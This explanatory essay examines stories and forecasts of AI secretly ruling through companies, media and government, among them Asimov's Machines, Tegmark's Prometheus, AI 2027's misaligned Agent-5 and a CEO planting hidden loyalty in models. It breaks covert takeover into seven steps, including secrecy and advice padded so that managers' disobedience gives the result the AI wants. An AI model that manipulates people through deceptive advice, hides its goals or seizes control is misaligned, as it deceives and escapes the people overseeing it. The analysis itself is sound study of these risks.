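# Stories in which AI rules in secret through companies, media and government

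## The stories and the steps they share

In a few stories and forecasts, an artificial intelligence comes to run the world and hardly anybody notices. Parliaments, company boards and newspapers carry on as before, but an AI, or the few people who own one, makes the decisions that matter. Isaac Asimov wrote an early version in 1950, and for decades the idea stayed in fiction. It moved into forecasting in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project, a small research group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, began to publish scenarios in which something similar happens. These scenarios have dates and characters, as a story does, but they are meant to be judged as predictions.

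The common element in these stories is covert rule, in which an AI or its owners have real control over a society's main decisions while human institutions keep their offices and do not know about that control. This definition excludes many things that people worry about. A lobbyist who wins a Senate vote has influence, but far less than control over the main decisions. A general who dissolves parliament has control, but parliament has lost its office and knows it. The definition also excludes a government that hands its budget to a computer in full view of the voters.

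### Five stories and who rules in them

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" closes his collection *I, Robot*. Four great computers, the Machines, plan the world economy, and human officials carry out their instructions. When small errors appear in production, the head of the world government suspects sabotage. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines make the errors on purpose, to ease their opponents out of influential positions. Asimov's robots obey a law against harming any human being, and the Machines have widened it into a duty to protect humanity as a whole, so they rule for what they see as its good. The head of government finds this horrible and Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, but neither can do anything about it.

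The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the Omega story, which Nautilus magazine also published as *The Last Invention of Man*. A team inside a technology company, the Omegas, builds an AI named Prometheus that is at first good only at programming better AIs. Within days it is far ahead of its makers. The Omegas keep it in a locked server room with no internet connection and read its output on a computer they control, because they do not know how its goals will change as it improves itself. They turn its work into money, companies, news channels and finally election victories, until a private body called the Humanitarian Alliance does most of what governments used to do. People rule in this version, but in a later chapter Tegmark retells the story with Prometheus escaping, in one version by exploiting the grief of a team member whose wife has died, and then taking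 over the world for its own ends.

The two versions differ less than they seem to. In the prelude, Prometheus already draws up the growth plan, advises on whom to bribe and picks the candidates for office. The Omegas approve plans they could not have made and can only partly check, so they rule only as long as Prometheus is honest with them.

In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, AI rules instead of humans. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027. Its model Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A committee of executives and officials hears the warnings but votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December, cabinet members and military leaders are talking to Agent-5, most of them for hours a day,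 and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always do what it recommends. In 2029 it strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the two AIs' joint successor kills nearly everyone.

The project also wrote a "slowdown" ending, in which the company catches the problem in time. Even in that ending, according to the project's own summary, the superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) answers to a small committee of company leaders and officials, who hold power over humanity's future. One person might instead hold that power alone, a possibility the group explored in October 2025 in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (the CEO scenario). OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to a copy of the company's AI that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and he orders it to plant a secret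 loyalty in future models, so that they serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Government oversight arrives a few months too late. The President ends up a figurehead, and the group compares the CEO to a shogun, the military ruler who held real power in Japan while the emperor kept his throne. The CEO's rule is secret only for a time, because the AI gradually reveals the truth at the pace that causes the least outcry.

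That story needs four assumptions, which the paper lists: developers can give an AI the goals they intend, nobody can reliably inspect what goals an AI has, one company and one country are well ahead, and the CEO wants the power. The paper acknowledges a tension between the first two, since it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of having set a goal that no one can inspect. It also points out that a loyal AI and an AI that is using the CEO until it can discard him would look basically identical from outside, so the CEO might not know which one he has.

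In a fifth scenario, from early 2026 and again developed with the project's team, OpenBrain no longer has a commanding lead, because two American competitors are one month behind it. The US government finds Agent-4 probably misaligned and shuts it down, but by then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Agent-4 then offers itself to governments around the world, and more than a dozen start to use it. A rival American model, Elara-3, stays loyal to its makers. No single AI wins, and three of them settle the future by bargaining. The White House knows about the bargain but the other governments do not, so this is covert rule in Beijing but not in Washington.

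### Seven steps

Taken apart, the stories draw on one stock of seven steps:

- **Advice:** people act on what the AI recommends.
- **Money:** the AI or its owners earn enough to pay for the rest.
- **Ownership:** they acquire companies and property behind front companies (working businesses that hide who controls them) or shell companies (registered firms with little or no business of their own).
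- **Opinion:** they win over the public.
- **Office:** they win over the people who hold government posts, or choose them.
- **Secrecy:** nobody with the power to stop them finds out.
- **No rival:** nobody else has an AI able to challenge theirs. A single unchallenged power of this sort is called a singleton.

| Step | Asimov | Omega story | AI 2027 race ending | CEO scenario | Early 2026 scenario |
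|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Officials follow the Machines' answers | Only the Omegas consult Prometheus | Senior officials rely on Agent-5 | Agent-5 advises everyone, and the CEO best | Each AI advises the governments that run it |
| Money | Skipped | Online piecework, then films and series | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |
| Ownership | Skipped | Shell companies and proxies | Skipped | No fronts; the state gives OpenBrain its rivals' computers | Skipped |
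| Opinion | Skipped | News channels and online courses | Barely told | Social media feeds favour the CEO | Disguised bots spread anti-American stories |
| Office | Skipped | Candidates groomed for election | Officials already in post come to depend on it | The CEO's people replace the President's advisers | Governments choose to host Agent-4 |
| Secrecy | Hides the purpose of the errors | Hides that the AI exists | Hides the AI's goals | Hides the AI's loyalty | Hides the bargain from most governments |
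| No rival | The four Machines act as one | No other advanced AI appears | A deal with China's AI | American rivals absorbed, China bargained with | Skipped |

Only the Omegas go through all seven steps, because they start with an AI but no budget they can openly spend, no customers and no standing with any government. Agent-5 starts inside the leading company of a booming industry, with a government contract in place, so it doesn't need false names or film studios. The Machines start even closer to power, since the world economy already runs on their answers when their story begins.

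An AI that begins nearer to power has less to do, but the unlikely part of the story then comes earlier, when people put the AI in that position. Asimov leaves this part out. *AI 2027* covers it at length, and its most important event may well be the committee's vote, which the humans take knowing about the warnings.

The secrecy row matters because hiding the existence of a superintelligence, as the Omegas do, takes much more work than hiding the goals of one that everybody uses and likes. Evidence about how long conspiracies last is far more relevant to hiding a superintelligence's existence than to hiding its goals.

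### How likely is a story with many steps?

A story comes true only if every step in it does. Its probability is that of the first step, times that of the second given that the first has happened, and so on:

P(story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

If each of six steps has a probability of 0.8, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. A seventh step at 0.8 lowers the chance to 0.21. If each of the seven has a probability of only 0.5, the chance that all of them happen is below 1%. A reader who finds each chapter of the Omega story quite believable should still think the whole story improbable.

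Most people intuitively find a story more likely when it includes more detail. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described what they called the conjunction fallacy, the habit of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In one test, at a 1982 congress in Istanbul, they asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet the forecasters who read about Poland gave a figure about three times as high. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, which made it easy to imagine.

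In a 2007 essay on generalizing from fictional evidence, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned that readers treat a novel as if its events had happened, even though they know the novelist chose those events to make a good plot. As a result, discussions of AI start with a film and reason from it.

Both warnings apply to *AI 2027*, which is detailed enough to give the count of a committee vote. *AI 2027* defends this detail on the grounds that claims about the future are often too vague to check, and that writing a concrete scenario exposed questions an abstract one would have let its writers skip. This seems right, as long as one separates the steps the outcome depends on from the incidental details. The story needs a group of frightened people to decide to carry on, but the vote doesn't have to be exactly six to four.

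Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can give too low an answer, partly because people tend to forget that success at one step is evidence about the next. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee, gave each an even chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Similarly, an AI that has won the trust of a cabinet is probably also good at hiding its aims, so the later steps should have higher probabilities than they would if each were judged by itself.

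A better reply to the conjunction argument is that the calculation covers only one story, while the worry is about a class of them. The AI Futures Project makes this point in the notes to the CEO scenario. The usurper could instead be a head of state or a small group. The AI's loyalty could be half hidden in the company's published rules for it, and those who notice could stay quiet. Or a few people might have better access to the strongest AI than everyone else. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, again about 0.26.

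The strength of this reply depends on how much the routes have in common. If all the stories need secrecy, the chance that any of them happens can't be higher than the chance of keeping the secret. Judging by the table, money and ownership are optional, but advice and secrecy appear in every column, and all but one of the stories include some way of dealing with rivals. Doubts about how the Omegas make their first million therefore do little to weaken the general idea, while a good argument that such a secret must come out would undermine nearly all of it.

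The project members' guesses for the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator of the world range from 2% to 20%, assuming that the AIs themselves do not take over. Their guesses would be higher if they included cases where several people share power. The estimates cover every way a CEO might do this, including the one in their story. The tenfold spread within one small team suggests that there is little evidence to go on.

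### Three grades of evidence

Estimates like these need some anchor in what has already happened, and the steps differ a great deal in this respect. A rough grading is enough to keep them apart:

- **AI has done it.** AI systems already speed up AI research, for instance, which is where *AI 2027* begins.
- **Only humans have done it.** People have long hidden the ownership of companies behind other companies, and advisers have ruled through weak kings. Such cases are good evidence that institutions can be fooled in this way. They leave open whether an AI could do the fooling.
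- **Nobody has done it.** No one has ever secretly governed the whole world, and no two superintelligences have made a treaty. Here there is only argument.

Each grade applies to a step at the scale the story requires. A program that earns a few hundred dollars online is doing the same kind of thing as Prometheus, but that money would not pay for one of Prometheus's films. It also matters whether the AI took the step in the real world or in a test that researchers built to see whether it would. Grades go out of date as AI systems do more, which can only raise them.

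### The forecasters' dates

In the introduction to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," but called the scenario one of many possible futures. The project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It first wrote the race ending, which it considered the most plausible course, and then the slowdown ending.

When the scenario came out, its authors' median estimates were somewhat later than the year in the title. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the authors, explained at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the point where AI research by AIs begins to accelerate rapidly) had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Other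 team members had medians running into the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

After that, the forecast dates moved later and then earlier again. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human programmers, was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90% in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said their biggest error was a forecast of how much the public would care about AI, and they saw no sign that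 China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026. The part of the scenario that describes covert rule has not yet been tested, because Agent-5 does not start its politicking until November 2027.

The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November 2026. It drew on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The update calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the boldest in the group, had given under a 4% chance of such a pace by November. All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately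 slows things down. A company would sooner rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The scenario had put its arrival in August 2027. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They wrote that they had published in a hurry and that the modelling might contain mistakes, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

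Some sympathetic readers think the forecasts have now moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change, and thinks people who had followed the companies' own statements should have moved much of the way months earlier. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that others have begun to expect full superintelligence that year.

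The steps in these stories mostly don't depend on the dates. The CEO scenario uses the dates from *AI 2027* to be concrete, and predicts the same dynamics on a slower timeline. A later date would mainly give governments more time to set up oversight before an AI can hide its goals, which they do a few months too late in the CEO's story.

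## Steering an economy through advice

"The Evitable Conflict" relies almost entirely on one of the seven steps, advice. Asimov set the story in 2052, with one Machine for each of the Earth's four regions. The Machines have no police and no money of their own. They answer questions about steel, food and canals, and people act on the answers because earlier ones turned out well. Anyone may ignore a Machine, so Asimov has to explain how the Machines could rule without any power to enforce their advice.

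### Byerley's tour

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks Susan Calvin to his study in New York because some small things have gone wrong. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have fallen short since the spring, and a food plant at Tientsin in China has laid off workers. None of this does much damage, but the Machines are not supposed to make errors. When Byerley told the research director of U.S. Robots to check them, the director said that no human could. Mathematicians had designed an electronic brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and repeated this for ten rounds. When Byerley then had the steel figures fed back to the Machine and asked it to account for the surplus, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

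He goes to see the four regional heads. In Shanghai, Ching Hso-lin mentions Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant. The Machine allowed a more efficient competitor to open in the same city and, oddly, never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge. He lost the plant and now works for the competitor as an engineer, with less pay and responsibility. In the Tropic Region, Lincoln Ngoma blames the canal's delay on a cave-in. The engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, had used calculations that ignored heavy rain. Villafranca insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time, but nobody believed him and he quit.

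The head of the European Region, Madame Szegeczowska, wonders whether the northern company that runs the Almaden mines has been consulting its Machine. The company is now selling out to a group of Spaniards. In Ottawa, Hiram Mackenzie assures Byerley that nobody could have fed a Machine false data, because it rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data.

Byerley notices that Vrasayana, Villafranca, five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men behind Almaden belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer. He concludes that they are ignoring good advice on purpose, to destroy the public's faith in the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and bar its members from every responsible post.

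These men have all done badly, and Calvin thinks the Machines intended it. She reasons that economic disruption harms humanity most and that destroying the Machines would be the most likely cause of it, so they act against the few people who might destroy them, hurting each as little as they can. The Machine would not explain the steel figures because knowing this would make people unhappy. She admits that she is guessing. Calvin also thinks Byerley, the man she is talking to, is a robot passing as human, though he later has his body destroyed and nobody can ever prove it.

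### Advice that allows for disobedience

Byerley's theory of sabotage rests on the fact that a Machine can't make anyone obey. Calvin replies that it doesn't need to, because each time an executive departs from its advice, the departure becomes data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far and in which direction he strays, and biases its next answer so that his disobedience produces the intended result.

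Asimov gives no figures, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the Machine wants q tons from a manager who always cuts its figure by a fraction c. It should recommend

r = q / (1 − c)

For 100 tons from a manager who always cuts 10%, that is 100 / 0.9, or 111.1 tons. The manager takes off his usual 10%, feels independent, and makes 100. The trouble starts when he does something else:

| What the manager does | Output if told 100 tons | Output if told 111.1 tons |
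|---|---|---|
| Cuts 10%, as expected | 90 | 100 |
| Catches on and cuts 20% | 80 | 88.9 |
| Decides to obey | 100 | 111.1 |

The inflated figure produces exactly the right result only if the manager behaves as the Machine expected. If the manager starts to obey, the result is worse than if the Machine had given the true figure.

Compensation works on managers who react to the advice, even perversely, but fails on those who ignore it. A manager who has decided on 90 tons, for example, will make 90 whatever the Machine recommends. If it recommends 100, he seems to be cutting 10%, so it next recommends 111.1. He still makes 90, which now looks like a cut of 19%, so the next recommendation is 123.5, and the one after that 137.2. The recommendations rise indefinitely without changing his output.

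A planner concerned with the world's total steel supply can tolerate managers whose cuts vary at random. If a manager cuts anywhere between nothing and 20%, the recommendation of 111.1 gives anything from 88.9 to 111.1 tons, so output in any single month is unreliable. But across 10,000 such managers, all varying independently, the errors largely cancel out, and total output would usually be within about a tenth of one percent of the plan. A much more serious problem would arise if all 10,000 changed their habits in the same month because a newspaper had told them that the figures were padded.

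Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that governments cannot safely predict the effects of a new policy from patterns in past data, because those patterns come from people's decisions, and people decide differently once the policy changes. The manager's 10% is such a pattern, since it was his response to honest advice. Once the Machine uses that pattern, its advice is no longer honest, and he may respond differently.

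Soviet planning had a similar problem, even though it was done openly. Factory managers hid part of their capacity because planners based next year's target on this year's output. Planners knew this and set targets higher than the reported capacity, and managers who expected inflated targets had more reason to hide capacity. A superintelligent planner might do better by predicting when each manager will grow suspicious, but it would need to know what the manager believes about the planner, which is much harder to learn than how much he cuts on average. It would be easier to make sure he never suspects, so the method depends on secrecy from the start.

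Correcting for disobedience doesn't remove an opponent, so the story has opponents removed in other ways. Villafranca, if he was telling the truth, was removed because he followed an answer that the Machine later replaced. Vrasayana was removed through advice that the Machine gave to somebody else. A member of the Society who stopped consulting the Machine could no longer be removed the way Villafranca was, but he could still be removed the way Vrasayana was, as long as his competitors kept following its advice. The method used on Villafranca also has a weakness, because a saved copy of the first answer would have cleared him.

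### Compensating advice in real systems

Operations researchers have worked on an open version of the Machine's problem. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a person who follows an algorithm's recommendation part of the time and otherwise falls back on old habits. What happens in practice is then a mixture:

actual behaviour = θ × recommended behaviour + (1 − θ) × habit

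Here θ is the adherence level, from 0 for someone who never follows the advice to 1 for someone who always does. The algorithm has to find the recommendation that gives the best results after mixing. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this calculation is tractable. They also show that if the algorithm instead assumes perfect adherence, even rare departures from its plan can leave things far worse than having no algorithm.

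A driver with a navigation system shows why. Suppose the fastest route has ten tricky turns, and missing any of them means a long detour. A driver with a 90% chance of following each instruction will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, so the slower main road is better advice. The navigation system picks a plan that still works when the driver follows only part of it, whereas the Machine Calvin describes pads a number and relies on the manager to remove the padding. The navigation system's advice would work just as well if it told the driver why it chose that route.

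*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) adds the learning that Calvin's account requires. Its algorithm has no initial data on how often a person follows its recommendations, so it estimates this from the person's actions and revises its recommendations as it runs.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attempt in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software tells packers which box to use. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they knew better than the software and sometimes because the instructions were too difficult to carry out. The researchers trained a model to predict which orders a packer would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those orders in advance. In a randomised trial, this reduced switching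 to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut the average packing time for those packages by 4.5%.

Software already predicts human disobedience and adjusts its instructions accordingly, which puts this step in the top grade of evidence, though only for packing cardboard boxes. The software gave packers instructions they were more likely to accept, but they still overrode nearly a quarter of the adjusted instructions. No experiment of this kind has tested the Machine's trick of giving an instruction in the expectation that someone will change it.

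### How far people follow an algorithm

Asimov assumes that nearly everyone complies, which leaves only a few rebels to correct for. Ching calls his post largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. Real managers have been much less compliant. In a field experiment cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, merchants at a car parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Their overrides helped with newer products, for which the tool had little sales history, but hurt with products in decline.

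Results from laboratory experiments are more mixed. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experts in their study discounted the advice, which made them less accurate. The factory heads and directors in the Society for Humanity are roughly comparable to these experts.

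A 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst's team comes closest to the Machine's method. People were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. An AI that rules through advice could exploit this by letting executives adjust its figures within limits and choosing figures that allow for their changes.

When people do override an algorithm, they mostly make things worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most did no better than chance. This fits Byerley's remark that anyone who disobeys a Machine gets poorer results. Over the years, such losses might reduce the number of people who disobey without any plot, as firms dismissed or outcompeted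 them.

Advice can still achieve things that direct control cannot. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Some analysts received their case lists from an algorithm and others from their managers. Separately, the researchers attached suggested completion dates to randomly selected cases. Assigning cases by algorithm instead of through managers cut timely completion by 5 percentage points, while suggesting a date raised it by about 4.

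Amazon came to the opposite conclusion about its warehouses. It decided that recommendations alone would not change behaviour and made "hard enforcement" its goal for 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report on internal documents, managers had repeatedly overridden, disabled or dodged programs that recommend where to move workers. They thought the software missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that some asked their superiors to turn the staffing controls off.

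Near-universal compliance is therefore a poor assumption for the systems in these studies, most of which handled one narrow task and were visibly wrong some of the time. People should follow better advice more often, and officials who consult an AI for hours a day, as they do in *AI 2027*, would be easier to steer than a merchant looking at one figure. But a ruler whose advice people follow 30% of the time would have to do much more than correct a few rebels, and even Amazon, which could give orders, did not think advice was enough.

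### Whether a planner can know enough

Economists were already arguing about planning when Asimov invented his Machines. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts the dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners could not allocate resources efficiently without private ownership, because things like machinery would have no true market prices. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a well-informed planning board could set the prices itself. Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that no board could be that well informed, because the knowledge that matters is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns one place at one moment, such as a half-empty truck or some surplus stock, and much of it is hard to put into words.

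In the 1960s, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in under a second. Hayek's objection was that nobody could supply the numbers to put into them. In a 2023 column reprinted by Khaleej Times, Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek on knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and concludes that even an all-powerful language model could not handle such knowledge.

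The story contains the same objection. Mackenzie tells Byerley that a cotton buyer grades a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, teasing it apart, and perhaps listening to it and touching it with his tongue. He then assigns the bale to one of about a dozen classes. No chemist knows quite what the buyer is testing, and the buyer can't explain it himself, so there is no data to give the Machine. Ngoma gives a simpler example, in which work in Mexico fell behind because there were too few women in the neighbourhood, and nobody had thought to give the Machine data on that.

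Asimov's cotton example no longer works well as a case of what machines cannot do. The US Department of Agriculture now grades American cotton largely with instruments, which measure properties such as the length, strength and colour of the fibres. Engineers found measurements that served the purpose without having to capture the buyer's feel for a tuft. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will overcome such limits widely by digitising records, learning unspoken skills from traces of experts at work, and finding patterns that no human knew.

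They put the consequences into a model with a headquarters and N local managers. Central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could get without headquarters. Headquarters can process information from only K of the N units. Provided the managers are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

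λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 units and an α of 0.2, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 12 before central ownership is certain to be better, if headquarters can track only ten units. The required factor falls to about 1.2 if headquarters can track all 100. When managers cannot pass on their local knowledge, it is better in the model for them to own the units they run, partly because owners have more reason to learn about their own business.

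Retailers have been shifting decisions to computers for decades. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Mrs. Fields could give its managers orders, but the Machines have to plan for people who may refuse, and they rely on those same people for data.

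Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for some lasting limits, including rare situations with little or no past data, though they expect these limits to matter less as AI improves. Mackenzie's safeguard against false data would make rare situations harder to handle, because a Machine that rejects any figure at odds with all its others, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees in Iowa, will also reject the first true report of something new.

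### Predicting people and consequences

Calvin's explanation requires the Machines to foresee how a particular engineer will react to a particular answer, and which company directors could become dangerous. Social scientists have had little success predicting individual lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained roughly 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

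Newer work with more data and better models has narrowed the gap for some outcomes. In 2023 a group led from the Technical University of Denmark trained a model, built much like a language model, on the work and health records of Denmark's population. In a test group of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years, the model correctly identified who had died about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when Salganik's group went back and interviewed 40 of the American families, it found that some outcomes remained hard to predict because they had depended on events after the last survey, or on things that no survey had asked about.

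The Machines' task is easier in one respect, because they watch the same executive answer the same sort of question month after month. This makes it more like the Alibaba warehouse case than like predicting a nine-year-old's future. Choosing whom to remove is harder, because the Machines have to foresee a rare act of rebellion by someone who has never rebelled before.

AI has become much better at forecasting public events, and in 2026 it caught up with the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells those superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair. The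 forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest that avoids this problem because humans and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

Most of those questions are about what will happen, but a planner has to know what will happen if it makes a particular recommendation. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was improving at conditional questions but was still behind the top superforecasters.

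Working out cause and effect is harder still. A bad economy may follow a party's victory because the economy was already bad and voters were angry about it. The institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Asimov's Machines can't replay the real economy, but they could run trials on it by giving different advice to similar factories. Those trials would look rather like the small unexplained faults that worried Byerley.

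Alexander also notes that forecasters keep getting AI itself wrong. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. A Machine that plans the world economy would meet this problem everywhere, because it is itself a large part of what it has to predict.

Hayek believed that market prices combine scattered knowledge better than any committee, and ForecastBench offers a small test of that. On some questions, the forecasters see the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. The pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters, human and AI, and found that 442 had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Some AI companies claim better results from their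 own trading. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one founder reports that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If AI can do this regularly, its forecasts contain information that market prices miss. But it still draws on those prices, which a planner that replaced markets would not have.

The last assumption is that the four Machines act as one. Each treats the others' results as reliable data, so a hidden bias in one would cause errors in the rest unless all four shared the purpose behind it. Asimov assumes they agree because they obey the same law, and never considers whether they might become rivals.

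### Later robots and the 2004 film

Asimov returned to the idea for the rest of his career and grew less sure that it would work. "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) makes fun of it. Everyone credits a giant computer with the victory, but the computer never really steered anything. Three men confess to one another that each tampered with his part of the process because he didn't trust it.

In "The Evitable Conflict" the duty to humanity as a whole is only Calvin's inference. The novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) makes it a formal rule, the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the law against harming individuals. Two robots, R. Daneel Olivaw and R. Giskard Reventlov, work out the law themselves but struggle to apply it, because nobody can measure harm to humanity the way they can see harm to a person. Giskard allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, hoping to drive people out to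 settle the galaxy, but his doubt about whether he was right destroys him.

Daneel survives and steers human history for some 20,000 years. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) he serves under a human name as chief adviser to the galactic emperor. He doesn't have to rely on people's predictable habits as the Machines do, because Giskard gave him the power to adjust minds directly. He also encourages the mathematician Hari Seldon to develop psychohistory, a science that predicts the behaviour of whole populations. Unlike the Machines, psychohistory cannot predict individuals and works only if the population doesn't know the predictions. Asimov had set out both conditions in his Foundation stories decades earlier, and the second is close to the Lucas critique.

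In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, the central computer, VIKI, also follows a law widened to protect humanity as a whole, but it uses force instead of advice. It reasons that people must lose some of their freedom for humanity to survive, and sends robots into the streets to confine people to their homes. Everyone can see what is happening, so crowds fight back, and a detective and his allies destroy the computer that same night. Byerley has no such chance to resist because his only evidence is a late canal, a surplus of steel and Calvin's guess.

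## Earning money without attracting notice

Asimov's Machines never have to earn money, but Tegmark's Omegas need a great deal of it and can't ask their finance chief for a large sum without raising questions. Tegmark gives enough figures to check how they get it.

### The first million

Prometheus starts redesigning itself at nine on a Friday morning, and by nightfall the Omegas have put it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a real marketplace where people do online jobs, such as transcribing a recording or describing a web page, for small payments. Prometheus can do about half the types of job acceptably, and it writes a small program for each type that does only that job. The Omegas run these programs on computers they rent from Amazon, using thousands of accounts they opened earlier for people who don't exist. Each dollar spent on computing earns more than two dollars. Customers pay after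 about eight hours, and the Omegas spend the money on more computing.

Their money therefore doubles every eight hours:

money after t hours = starting sum × 2^(t/8)

This comes to 9% an hour, or eightfold a day, which matches the figures in the Nautilus text. Tegmark doesn't give the starting sum, but it can't have been large. By Sunday the team is making about $1 million a day. At three rounds a day, that means spending about $333,000 on computing in each round. Working back 36 hours to Friday evening gives a starting sum of roughly $15,000, which a few people could put on their credit cards.

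The Omegas' earnings level off at about $1 million a day because they are running out of jobs to do and because earning more would attract attention. Prometheus gets cleverer all weekend, but this doesn't increase the supply of jobs such as transcribing recordings. If nothing had stopped the growth, $15,000 would have become $31 billion within a week, and more than the world's annual output by the eleventh day.

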